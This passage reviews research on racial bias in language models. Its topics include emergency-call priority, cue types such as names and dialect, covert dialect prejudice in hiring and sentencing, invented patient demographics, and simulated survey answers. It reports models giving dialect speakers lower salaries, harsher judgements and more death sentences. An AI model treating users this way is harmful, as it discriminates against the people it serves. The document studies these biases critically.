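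These effects tend to be larger when a case is ambiguous. Guey and colleagues ran 15 scenarios, including some about gender and religious dress. In the six with violence in progress, the average change in priority, ignoring direction, was 0.015 levels, compared with 0.207 in the other nine, which were more ambiguous. The imaging decisions for heart patients and the gaps for risky loans follow the same pattern.

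This pattern would appear even if a label shifted the model's log-odds by the same amount in every case. Suppose the label lowers the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of "yes" and the chance of "no") by 1. A 50% chance then falls to 27%, a 90% chance to 77% and a 99% chance only to 97%. The contrast is sharper in the mortgage and dispatch experiments, where the models always gave their most likely answer, so a small shift changes the answer only if two answers are nearly tied. A fair result on easy cases is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores race, and an audit needs to include close cases.

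However, ambiguity doesn't explain whether a label raises or lowers a call's priority. The cases of the drunk man outside the bar and the man who followed the caller home are both unclear, yet the same label raised the priority of one and lowered that of the other. Signs that a suspect was Muslim also shifted priority in both directions. In English, they raised the priority of a call about an abandoned bag in the subway by 0.385 levels and lowered that of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233.

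Differences in instructions may explain some of the disagreement between studies. The dispatch prompt told the models to judge solely by the nature and circumstances of the incident, while the basic mortgage prompt listed race alongside income and credit score, as if it were another factor to weigh. Since one sentence about bias removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap, the dispatch instruction might have suppressed larger effects, though some effects remained. Guey and colleagues used the same instruction throughout, so we can't tell from their results how much it helped.

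Asking a model to explain its reasoning reduces bias less reliably than telling it not to be biased. When Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT explain its thinking before it answered, the gap between white and Black patients in recommendations for imaging and stress tests shrank from 13.7 to 5.7 points. For beta blockers, another heart drug, the gap grew slightly, from 9.5 to 11.0 points, and the recommendation rate fell for both groups.

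Race also has a different meaning in each task. In a diagnosis, it can be weak evidence about a disease. In a loan decision, it has no legitimate use. In an emergency call, it helps officers find the right person, but the model may also infer something about the caller from it. Someone who reports that a Black man is following them might be in danger, or might have misread an innocent walk home because of prejudice. A model that has learned about such mistaken calls could discount the caller's fear and give the call a lower priority. In the other scenario, the caller describes the man outside the bar harassing passers-by, so the caller is less likely to have misread his behavior. This would explain why the priority moved in opposite directions in the two scenarios, but no one has tested it. A simple test would add a version in which the caller says "a white man" and another in which the caller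 says "a tall man". If only "a Black man" lowered the priority, suspicion of the caller would become a much more plausible explanation.

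## Do names and dialect have the same effect as a stated race?

People seldom tell a chatbot their race, but their name, dialect or earlier conversations may suggest it. Researchers often test only one of these cues and treat the result as the effect of race in general, but different cues can have different effects. In the mortgage study, a name changed approvals much less than the word "Black" did, and in the requests for neighbourhoods, dialect made almost no difference.

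### One question, four cues

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Manuel Tonneau and colleagues compared four cues on the same questions. In one question, a user with two days of unexplained weight loss asked whether to see a doctor. In others, the user described a job offer and asked what salary to request, or described unpaid overtime and asked whether the employer was breaking the law. The researchers picked questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the user's race, and they limited the models to answering with a yes, a no or a number. They combined the questions and cues into 14.8 million prompts, which they gave to Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.2 and OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

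The researchers gave a name or a stated race in a short note before the question, such as "User name is Tyrone" or "User is a Black male", like the notes some chatbots keep about a user. For the third cue, they put a real past conversation between a Black or white American and a chatbot before the question. For dialect, another model translated the question into African American English, so that "I have had" became "I done had", and a native speaker checked the wording. There was no matching white dialect, so the dialect test compared the translated question with the original.

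For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far each cue moved the average answer from the no-cue baseline. Each cue then had a list of thousands of deviations, one per question. The correlation between two cues' lists shows whether the cues move answers to the same questions in the same direction, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

These correlations are harder to interpret than they look, because all the lists share one baseline. If a model happens to answer no in the baseline, every cue will seem to have pushed that answer toward yes. Cues with no effect at all would therefore still produce correlated lists. With b answers per question in the baseline and n₁ and n₂ answers for the two cues, the expected correlation between two such lists is:

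r = (1/b) / √[(1/b + 1/n₁) × (1/b + 1/n₂)]

In each run, a question had one version without a cue and one in dialect. For a Black user, it also had 11 versions with a stated race and 100 for each list of names or collection of past conversations. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the last column:

| Pair of cues | Reported correlation | Expected if no cue had any effect |
|---|---|---|
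| Names from two different lists | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Past conversations from two collections | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Names and stated race | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Dialect and the other cues | 0.49 | About 0.70 |

Names would have scored 0.99 even if they had no effect, so the score isn't evidence of a consistent effect. Dialect scored low partly because there was only one version of each question. But the results for names and stated race agreed less than they would have if neither cue had any effect, and the same was true of dialect and the other cues. The cues must therefore have affected at least some questions differently.

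Tonneau and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.98 between Black and white versions of the same cue, but only 0.66 between different cues for the same race. They conclude that the kind of cue affects the answers more than the race it signals. That is probably right, although the shared baseline inflates the 0.98 too.

### Why the gap changes direction

The study tested three models on three kinds of advice. For each of the nine combinations, the researchers divided the average answer for Black users by the average answer for white users, separately for every cue. In eight of the nine, one cue favoured Black users and another favoured white users, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, for example, it told Black users that the law was on their side about 4% less often than it told white users under the cue with the lowest ratio (0.959), and about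 2% more often under the cue with the highest (1.024).

The direction changes so easily because the gaps are small, with every ratio in the study between 0.92 and 1.08. When race makes so little difference, anything else a cue brings into the prompt, such as the topic of an earlier conversation, can determine which group comes out ahead. The study also used about a million salary prompts for each list of names, so even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Llama's salary advice reversed direction, but its ratios ranged only from 0.994 to 1.015. On a salary of $100,000, that is between $600 less and $1,500 more for Black users, a difference few users would notice.

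Dialect gave a different result from the majority of cues in six of the nine combinations, more often than past conversations or names did. It is also the only cue whose ratio doesn't measure a true gap between groups, because the "white" version is the question with no cue. Overall, a researcher who tested a single cue would have reached a different result from the majority in 32.4% of cases. Not all of these are reversals, because in some cases one cue showed no difference and most of the others did.

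*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found the same instability with seven models and a different set of tasks. The study compared groups by race, gender and age, with 24 comparisons for each cue. The groups received significantly different answers in 20 of the 24 comparisons when users stated the characteristic themselves, in 9 when the cue was real past conversations, and in 1 when it was a name in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

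The gap between Black and white users also reversed in two tasks when a statement of the user's race replaced a past conversation. The tasks were judging who was at fault in a personal dispute and writing about political issues. Weeber and colleagues didn't control the topics of the past conversations, so differences in topic may have caused the reversal.

### Dialect without a guess about race

A cue might work by leading the model to infer the user's race. To test this, Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. These are the shares of prompts with a Black cue that each model classified as Black:

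| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names (range over three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Past conversations (range over two collections) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Dialect can affect a model's answers even when the model doesn't classify the speaker as Black. OLMo 2 never classified a dialect speaker as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than the other two models' answers. It suggested salaries about 8% lower when the same question was written in African American English. If models reacted to race only when they inferred it, dialect should have had a far weaker effect than a stated race.

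The other possible route is the wording. Tonneau and colleagues measured it with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of American schooling a text requires. The original questions averaged a grade of 6.1. Dialect lowered it by 0.7, and a past conversation raised it by about 5. In a statistical model that included the intended race, the race that the language model inferred and the reading grade, the reading grade predicted the answers in all nine combinations, and the inferred race predicted them in seven. GPT-5.2 suggested $1,239 more when it inferred that the user was Black rather than white, while the intended race accounted for $238. The larger figure is less certain, because it was not statistically significant when the researchers re-estimated it for a second analysis with more measures of the wording.

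Reading grade can't be the main reason for OLMo's lower salaries. Its suggested salaries were 400 dollars higher for each extra grade, so a drop of 0.7 grades would lower a dialect speaker's salary by about 280 dollars, while an 8% cut to a salary of 50,000 dollars is 4,000 dollars. Something else about the wording must matter more, perhaps the dialect's words and grammar, which may appear in the training text alongside lower-paid work.

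As with the denials about neighbourhoods, a model's answer about a user's race doesn't show how it arrived at a salary. A Black user who writes in the dialect gets the same lower figure whether or not the model inferred their race. But the cause matters to an engineer trying to fix the problem, because training a model to ignore race wouldn't necessarily remove a penalty that doesn't depend on inferring it.

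### Favourable words about a group, hostile judgements of its speakers

The best-known contrast between stated race and dialect comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which tested 12 older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers gave each model a tweet in African American English or standard English, followed by words such as "a person who says this tends to be", and measured the probability of adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent". In separate prompts, they asked about African Americans explicitly.

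The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked most strongly to African Americans as a named group were all positive, including "brilliant", while those they linked most strongly to dialect speakers were all negative, including "lazy". The models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. Among defendants who had committed murder, they sentenced 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers to death.

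Hofmann and colleagues attribute the contrast to post-training on human ratings. They compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for the named group rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For dialect speakers it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. The two models probably differ in other ways, so the comparison suggests that post-training is the cause but doesn't isolate it. The explanation is plausible because raters can easily spot an insult to Black Americans, but a slightly worse judgement of someone who writes "I be so happy" looks ordinary unless they can compare it with the answer for the standard English version.

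Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with text full of errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard English didn't explain the stereotypes well.

The paper also claims that the models' stereotypes about dialect speakers were more negative than any that experiments had recorded among Americans about African Americans, even in the 1930s. This doesn't establish amplification, because the people in those experiments judged a group by its name, whereas the models judged the writers of particular tweets. To show that the models exaggerate human prejudice against the dialect, researchers would need to know how people judge the same tweets.

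Kondapally and colleagues present their findings as contrary to those of Hofmann and colleagues, because labelling the dialect widened the gap when two tweets appeared side by side. Both results can be true, because Hofmann and colleagues replaced the dialect with the name of a group, while Kondapally and colleagues kept the dialect and labelled it. A model might describe African Americans favourably in general and still judge a tweet more harshly when a label draws attention to its dialect.

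### Hiring judgements in newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested names and dialect on 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the first experiment, people introduced themselves in a few bland sentences, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home", and only the name changed. In the second, the name was not the cue. Instead, 15 introductions appeared in both standard and African American English. The models answered yes or no to questions about each person. These are the average differences in the share of yes answers:

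| Question | Black name minus white name | Dialect minus standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person hireable? | +3.1 points | −30.5 points |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −6.0 points | −14.8 points |
| Is this an educated speaker? | −2.0 points | −68.8 points |
| Is the tone professional? | −0.9 points | −77.4 points |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, but rated dialect speakers as less hireable. A hiring audit that used only names would have found a small bias in favour of Black applicants and missed the dialect penalty, which was ten times as large.

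Törnberg suggests that post-training has overcorrected on this one question. Discrimination against Black names in hiring is well known and easy to test, so developers have good reason to train against it, while few of them check whether a name affects judgements of self-discipline. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't include versions of the models without post-training. The advantage for Black names is also uncertain. It was not statistically significant in any single model, and although it ran in the same direction in all 19, they were tested on the same names and texts, so these are not 19 independent results. Some names were also weak signals of race, such as "Harriet" and "Chadwick" on the Black list.

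The evidence for a dialect penalty is much stronger, but the penalty isn't purely racial. Many people would call "ain't" unprofessional in an introduction regardless of who wrote it, and Törnberg didn't include informal standard English for comparison. Informality could explain much of the 77-point gap in professional tone, but it is a weaker explanation for the gap in self-discipline, because grammar isn't evidence of that trait.

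### Labels that bring out the stereotype

It would be convenient if models were always careful with a stated race and careless with an implied one. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found something less tidy. GPT-4 did well on standard tests of bias. When a question about two people gave too little information for an answer, the model said so 98% of the time. The researchers then gave it a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and told it to write "black" or "white" after each. They scored the result as follows, where N is the number of words in each combination:

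bias = N(black, unpleasant) / N(black) + N(white, pleasant) / N(white) − 1

In one example, GPT-4 wrote "black" after all eight unpleasant words and "white" after all eight pleasant ones. This gives a score of 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1, the highest possible. Across the eight models in the study, the racial bias was strongest with the word "black" and weaker with names of African origin. There was no bias for Hispanic and Asian names.

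The models' answers were more stereotyped with the racial label than with the names. The word "explicitly" in the paper's title refers to how directly a test asks about prejudice. The models showed bias when the question was indirect, even though the label itself was plain. Part of the effect may come from old associations with the colours themselves, black with gloom and white with purity, since the basic prompt didn't say that the words referred to race.

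Names still had an effect when Bai and colleagues asked for a decision. After writing profiles of two job candidates, GPT-4 tended to recommend the one with a Black name for a secretarial post and the one with a white name for an executive post. This task differed from Törnberg's hiring task, which produced a seemingly opposite result. GPT-4 had to divide two jobs between two people, while Törnberg's models judged one person at a time and could call everyone hireable.

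*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) also found that explicit labels led to more stereotyped characters than surnames did. Five open models wrote self-descriptions for imaginary people whom the prompt introduced either with a label ("a Hispanic woman") or with a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). The researchers counted the words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for white or male characters. Surnames produced fewer of these words than labels in all five models, and fewer Black characters who talked about "resilience" and "strength". When English prompts began "Think of" and used an explicit label, Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote about 70% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in another language, compared with none when the prompts used surnames.

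One reason may be that the models didn't always recognise the race a surname was meant to signal, and so couldn't apply stereotypes about that group. Lutz and colleagues chose "Jeanbaptiste" as a surname typical of Black Americans, but one model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris.

The surnames didn't make simulated opinions more accurate, either. OLMo 2 7B, which matched real survey answers best of the five models, had an average error of 0.14 with surnames, compared with 0.25 for random answers. With explicit labels, its error was also 0.14 when the prompt assigned the role, and 0.12 when the character stated their race in a mock interview. A researcher simulating a survey therefore has some reason to state the race, even though a writer who wants a believable character might prefer the surname.

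Evidence from other kinds of identity supports the idea that models stereotype less when a prompt states an identity than when it implies one. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) replaced labels such as "Muslim" with details such as praying five times a day, then asked models questions that the text didn't give enough information to answer. On a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 is fully stereotyped, eight open models averaged 0.05 with labels and 0.31 with the details. None of the three commercial models scored above 0.10 with the details.

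That sixfold increase doesn't directly measure the effect of race, because Vedula and colleagues had to drop race from the comparison. When they asked volunteers which group each detail suggested, the volunteers didn't agree enough on any racial detail, including blue eyes for white people. Some of the details they kept are also relevant evidence for the question the model has to answer. Wrinkles are a good sign that someone is old, and age does affect memory, so a model that picks the wrinkled person as the forgetful one is making a poor guess but not an arbitrary one.

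### From a test to ordinary use

Stating a person's race in the prompt is the right test for uses where race is explicit, such as a medical record with a field for race or a simulated survey. It can also reveal stereotypes worth looking for elsewhere, but it can't replace tests of conversations in which race is only implied. Weeber and colleagues warn that explicit statements may overestimate how differently models treat racial groups in ordinary use, and their results with names support this. With dialect, a stated-race test may underestimate the differences, or find favourable treatment where dialect speakers are treated unfavourably.

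Estimating the gap in ordinary use would require knowing how often each cue occurs as well as what it does. If each prompt contains at most one cue, then:

gap in use = sum over cues of [share of Black users with the cue − share of white users with the cue] × cue effect

Suppose that 30% of Black users and 2% of white users write in African American English, and that the dialect lowers the chance of a favourable answer by 10 percentage points. The average gap between Black and white users would then be 0.28 × 10 = 2.8 percentage points, even if stating either race changed nothing. Tonneau and colleagues make the same point without a numerical example, but neither they nor Weeber and colleagues measured how often real users give each cue. Companies that run chatbots could estimate these frequencies for names and dialect from their own records, though they would need to know the race of at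 least some users.

A chatbot's memory also makes stated race harder to separate from implied race. If a user once mentions being Black and the chatbot saves this in a note, the note may be added to the prompt every time the user later asks about something else, such as a job offer or a rash. The model then receives a prompt that states the user's race, even though the user may think race never came up in those conversations.

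## Do models exaggerate real differences between racial groups?

Researchers have real figures on how disease rates and survey answers differ between racial groups, so they can check whether models exaggerate the differences. Models often exaggerate the differences in disease rates, and the patients they invent are far too often Black. Most of the evidence suggests that models understate racial differences in opinion, even though they exaggerate political ones.

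### Patients invented for a disease

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, asked for imaginary American patients with 18 medical conditions. They used OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before answering. For every condition, each model answered ten versions of the prompt 100 times, which produced 36,000 cases in total. The researchers then took each racial group's share of the invented patients and subtracted its share of real US patients, as Zack and colleagues had done with GPT-4 in 2024. These are the median differences over the 18 conditions, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

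| Patients' race | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 points (−12 to +75) | +31 points (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 points (−56 to +33) | −21 points (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 points (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 points (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 points (−37 to 0) | −4.4 points (−35 to +47) |

GPT-4 overstated the share of Black patients by a median of 15 percentage points. All three models invented too many Black patients for conditions that people associate with Black Americans, such as sarcoidosis, lupus, pre-eclampsia and high blood pressure. But o3-mini understated the share of Black patients by 12 points in one condition, and DeepSeek-R1 understated it by 21 points in one condition. DeepSeek-R1 also overstated the share of Hispanic patients by 53 points in one condition and the share of Asian patients by 47 points in one condition.

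Docking and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may strengthen the stereotypes. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group without giving rates. The comparison with GPT-4 can't confirm this, because the GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study and the models differ in many other ways. A better test would be to give one model the same prompts with its reasoning switched on and off.

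These prompts state the disease and leave the model to choose the race, which is the reverse of a prompt that states race. To see what the invented patients would imply about each group's risk, take an example that Docking and colleagues use to explain their measure. Black patients make up 40% of real HIV cases in the United States, and a model makes 60% of its invented HIV patients Black. If Black people are 13% of the population, then:

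prevalence ratio = (Black share of patients / share of all others) ÷ (Black share of population / share of all others)

real patients: (0.40 / 0.60) ÷ (0.13 / 0.87) = 4.5

invented patients: (0.60 / 0.40) ÷ (0.13 / 0.87) = 10.0

In reality, then, HIV is about 4.5 times as common among Black people as among everyone else. If the invented patients were a fair sample, HIV would be 10 times as common. For a rare disease, this ratio is almost the same as the odds ratio that medical studies often report. An excess of 20 points more than doubles the ratio here, and the effect can be larger when the real difference is small. If a disease were equally common in every group, 13% of patients would be Black. Adding o3-mini's median excess of 44 points would raise their share to 57% and the ratio from 1 to 8.9.

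The calculation doesn't predict what a model will do when the prompt states race, because a model's answers in the two directions may not be consistent. GPT-5.4 often named sarcoidosis for Black patients in the experiment with missing images, which fits the excess of Black patients in the invented sarcoidosis cases. But studies that stated the patient's race have had mixed results. According to the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups, while another team found no significant racial difference in the accuracy of GPT-4's diagnoses.

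Some of the excess may also be unrelated to disease. The median excess was 44 points, so o3-mini overshot by roughly that much or more in half of the conditions, even though Docking and colleagues had chosen conditions with a variety of links to race and sex. Perhaps o3-mini tends to make any American patient Black unless something in the prompt suggests otherwise. Asking it for a patient without naming a disease would show how much of the excess remains.

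### The most common patient and the most distinctive one

Asking for one case is different from asking for a representative sample. Suppose that 40% of the people with some disease are Black, 35% are white and 25% belong to other groups. A textbook author who wants to describe the most common kind of patient will choose a Black patient. If a thousand authors do the same, all thousand patients will be Black, even though nobody has made a factual mistake. This becomes a problem when someone puts the cases together, for example in a teaching collection from which medical students learn what people with the disease look like.

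Docking and colleagues mention that the models might be choosing the most common patient, but this doesn't explain all of their results. White people are the largest racial group in the United States, so they are also the largest group of patients for any disease that affects all groups about equally. A model that always chose the most common patient would therefore make too many of these patients white, but both models wrote too few white patients in the median condition.

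A better fit may be that the models choose the most distinctive patient. Psychologists call this kind of distinctiveness representativeness, and Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, made it the basis of a mathematical theory of how people stereotype. A trait is representative of a group if it is more common there than in a comparison group:

representativeness of a trait for group A = P(trait | A) / P(trait | B)

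People who judge a group by its representative traits overestimate how common those traits are. In an invented example, two groups say how worried they are about something:

| Answer | Group A | Group B | Ratio A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not worried | 30% | 33% | 0.9 |
| Somewhat worried | 60% | 62% | 1.0 |
| Very worried | 10% | 5% | 2.0 |

Most people in both groups are somewhat worried, but "very worried" is the most representative answer for group A. A simple way to model the error is to multiply each of A's percentages by its ratio to B's, then rescale the results to total 100%. The share of A that seems very worried then rises from 10% to 19%. Doing the same for B, with the ratios inverted, lowers its apparent share from 5% to 2.4%. The gap grows from 5 points to about 17, although its direction is still correct.

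Bordalo and colleagues say that a stereotype of this kind contains a "kernel of truth". It can still be badly wrong, particularly when the groups are similar, because it focuses on their few differences. The stereotype may even consist of extreme types that are rare in the group, as "very worried" is in group A.

In the disease experiment, the "group" is people with the disease, the comparison group is the whole population, and the trait is race. Black people are 40% of HIV patients and 13% of the population, so the ratio is about 3. A racial group that is less common among patients than in the population has a ratio below 1, even if it has the most patients. A model that selected the most distinctive patient would therefore select a Black patient even if slightly more real patients were white.

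The results for sex also fit this account, since both models consistently overstated the share of whichever sex had more real patients. But there are about as many women as men, so the more common sex among patients is also the more distinctive one, and the results fit both explanations. The results for race can distinguish between them, at least in principle, because racial groups differ so much in size.

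Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested the theory on language models, though with political parties and not racial groups. They asked six models where the Republican and Democratic parties stood on issues such as health insurance, and compared the answers with how each party's supporters had described their own views. They measured exaggeration with a number, γ (gamma):

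predicted average for A = (1 + γ) × real average for A − γ × real average for B

If γ is zero, the prediction is accurate. If the same positive γ applies to both groups, the predicted gap is 1 + 2γ times the real one. People who answered the same questions had an average γ of 0.44, while the models' averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. GPT-4's was 0.89, which would make the gap about 2.8 times its real size, compared with 1.9 times for people. γ varied widely between questions. A party's politicians may hold more extreme views than its voters, in which case some of the apparent exaggeration is accurate, but that wouldn't explain why the models exaggerated more than people did.

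### How much does race explain?

Surveys offer a test in which the prompt does state race. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, took real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and gave four models their age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The models predicted how each person had answered questions about subjects such as happiness and confidence in banks. The researchers then asked how much of the variation in the answers each trait explained, using a measure called eta-squared:

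η² = variation between the groups' averages / total variation in the answers

stereotyping index = η² in the model's answers − η² in people's answers

If η² is 0, all groups have the same average answer. If it is 1, everyone within a group gives the same answer, and the groups differ. Suppose two equally large groups average 52 and 48 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group. The variance between the groups is 2² = 4 and the variance within them is 20² = 400, so η² = 4 / 404, or about 1%.

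In the American survey, the models exaggerated political differences the most. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. For attitudes to gender roles, political views explained about 10% of the variation among people and 60–69% in the models. Chen and colleagues also found that models greatly exaggerated differences between countries on an international survey, though those prompts did not include race.

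They don't report a separate result for race, although every American prompt included it and it was one of the traits they analysed. Even a separate result would rest on very little data, because η² requires answers with a natural order and only three of the ten American questions had them. The study therefore shows that models can treat a person's politics as if they determined the person's answers, but it doesn't show that models treat race the same way.

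The typical result is also weaker than the striking examples suggest. Random variation raises η² in a small sample, because groups' averages always differ a little by chance. With k groups and n respondents, chance alone produces an η² of about (k − 1) / (n − 1). The models answered each question for only about 100 people, so even if politics and race made no difference to the answers, η² would be about 6% for seven political groups and 2% for three racial groups. The figures for people come from thousands of respondents, so chance barely raises them. Across the models and prompts, the median index in the American survey ranged from 0.03 to 0.10, and chance may account for a good part of that, though it can't account for a figure as high as 67%.

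The same problem affects another of their findings, that the models' median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.3 to 4.1 times the real gap. In a small sample, chance widens the gap between the highest and lowest groups.

### Race alone and race among other traits

For race itself, better figures come from Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*. They told eight models to divide 1,000 imaginary members of a group among the answers to questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys. They then measured how far the group's answers were from the general population's, as the share of members who would have to change their answer to match it. These are the averages for real people and GPT-4o mini when the prompt gave one trait:

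| Trait | Real people | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Political party | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| Race | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Religion | 8.8% | 9.3% |

GPT-4o mini nearly doubled the effects of gender and party but exactly matched the average size of the effect of race. By this measure, the model reflected racial differences without amplifying them.

The match is less perfect than it looks, because it doesn't show whether the model changed the right answers. On a question about worry over jobs, 23% of Hispanic respondents would have had to change their answer to match the population, but the model gave Hispanic people the same answers as the average American. The model must have exaggerated other racial differences, offsetting cases like this one. Some of the racial groups in the surveys were also small, and random variation makes a small group look more distinctive than it is.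 The real figure for race may therefore be somewhat below 8%, which would mean GPT-4o mini exaggerated slightly overall.

Race lost much of its influence when the prompt combined it with a second trait. Rennard and Xypolopoulos detected this from the models' errors. A model makes different errors when the prompt describes a person as Black than when it describes a person as Republican. If the model used both facts for a Black Republican, its errors should resemble the two sets added together. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's comparisons, they looked more like the errors for one trait alone. Given random variation, that figure would be about 40% for a model that used both traits and 84% for a model that always ignored one. Newer models did no better, with 79% for GPT-5.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 5.

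Relative to its real importance, the models dropped race more often than any other trait. They kept it 9.5 percentage points less often than people's answers warranted, while they kept gender 12.5 points too often. GPT-4o mini tended to drop minority labels, including "Black", "Hispanic" and "Asian", but kept "white" too often. Versions of Llama and Mistral without post-training dropped race about as often, so the tendency in those two models can't come mainly from post-training that taught them to avoid treating race as important.

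The real opinions of people with two traits were close to the sum of the two traits' separate effects, so the models failed at something fairly simple. This failure matters in practice because researchers who simulate surveys usually describe each person by several traits.

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) asked 11 models to predict people's survey answers and found that the predicted differences between groups were typically only about a fifth as large as the real ones. Each prompt gave 15 facts about a real respondent, including race, and eight of that person's answers to other questions. For example, the share of people who thought that Washington should not make reducing economic inequality a priority was 20 points lower among Black respondents than among white ones, but seven of the 11 models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. A simple statistical model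 trained on other people's answers produced a gap of 17 points from the same information, so a closer estimate was possible.

The models reproduced differences in people's circumstances better than differences in their attitudes. They reproduced 76% of the differences in areas such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in areas such as views on what the government should do. For example, people with incomes of 100,000 dollars or more were 45 percentage points more likely to own shares or similar investments than those earning 30,000 to 50,000 dollars, and the median model produced a gap of 51 points. Share ownership is fairly easy to guess from income, but race is a much poorer guide to what someone thinks about inequality, even though racial groups differ on average.

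Models can also understate racial differences in health. For *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), researchers had models answer questions about mental health as people of a stated race. Real white people scored 0.755 points higher than real Asian people, but no model reproduced that gap. The models' scores were too high in general and showed almost none of the real racial differences.

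This looks inconsistent with the excess of Black patients in invented sarcoidosis cases. The reason may be that textbooks commonly link sarcoidosis with Black patients, whereas few people could say which of two racial groups has worse mental health. It may also matter that the mental-health prompts stated race and the disease prompts did not. Stating the patient's race and asking for the risk of sarcoidosis, with no other clues, would help separate the two explanations.

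### Exaggerated or invented?

A model may exaggerate a real difference or produce one that has no basis in reality. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They used inkblots and abstract art because these have no agreed meaning that a model could have learned.

In the first task, 300 people wrote down the objects, ideas and feelings that the pictures brought to mind. In the second, other people predicted what members of two groups would write, such as Republicans and Democrats. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 also did both tasks, with the prompt assigning them a group in the first. To measure how different the groups were, the researchers had a language model guess the group from the words alone. Guesses that are right 50% of the time are no better than chance. These are the ranges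 over five pairs of groups, with GPT-4o mini doing the guessing:

| Who responded | Correct guesses from their own responses | Correct guesses from their predictions about groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49–60% | 65–78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51–77% | 85–100% |
| Llama 3.2 | 60–81% | 79–97% |

People's own responses revealed very little about their group, but their predictions made the groups look more different. Zhao and colleagues call this exaggeration because the predictions stayed fairly close in meaning to what people had written. The models' predictions separated the groups more sharply and used ideas unrelated to the real responses, or to the models' own responses in the first task. The researchers call this "stereotype hallucination", and it persisted even when they trained a model further on participants' real responses.

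The two are harder to tell apart than their names suggest. Guesses about whether people were Republicans or Democrats, based on their own responses, were no better than chance, so there was hardly any real difference for people's predictions to exaggerate. The instructions also falsely claimed that research had found differences between the groups. This encouraged both people and models to come up with some, though both received the same claim. A language model that guesses from words may also most easily sort responses that match the stereotypes it has learned.

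None of the five pairs concerned race. The others were men and women, extroverts and introverts, city and country people, and morning and night people. The closest evidence on race comes from a second survey Wang and colleagues used, which covered national identity and recorded respondents' ethnic origin. When the models produced a clear difference between ethnic groups that really did differ, it was in the wrong direction almost half the time. For example, six of the 11 models made Americans of Mexican origin less likely than those of English origin to say that American ancestry is important for being truly American, although the real respondents of Mexican origin were more likely to say so. One might guess the same as the models about a group with many recent immigrants, but exaggerating the real difference could not have reversed it.

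Models also overstate effects that have nothing to do with social groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects that simulated published experiments, 156 in one and 70 in the other, and in both the models overestimated the effects. In the larger project, some models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model's answers may therefore change too much in response to anything an experimenter varies in a prompt, which is another reason to test placebo details alongside racial labels.

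### Can models exaggerate groups and flatten them?

The common objection that language models flatten social groups can mean two things. Wang and colleagues use "flatten" to mean that differences between groups become too small, which is the opposite of exaggerating them. Others use it to mean that a model makes the members of a group too much alike, which can easily happen while the model also exaggerates differences between groups.

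Eta-squared combines the two, because it divides the variation between groups by all of the variation. The first row here repeats the earlier example, and the others show how a model might change it:

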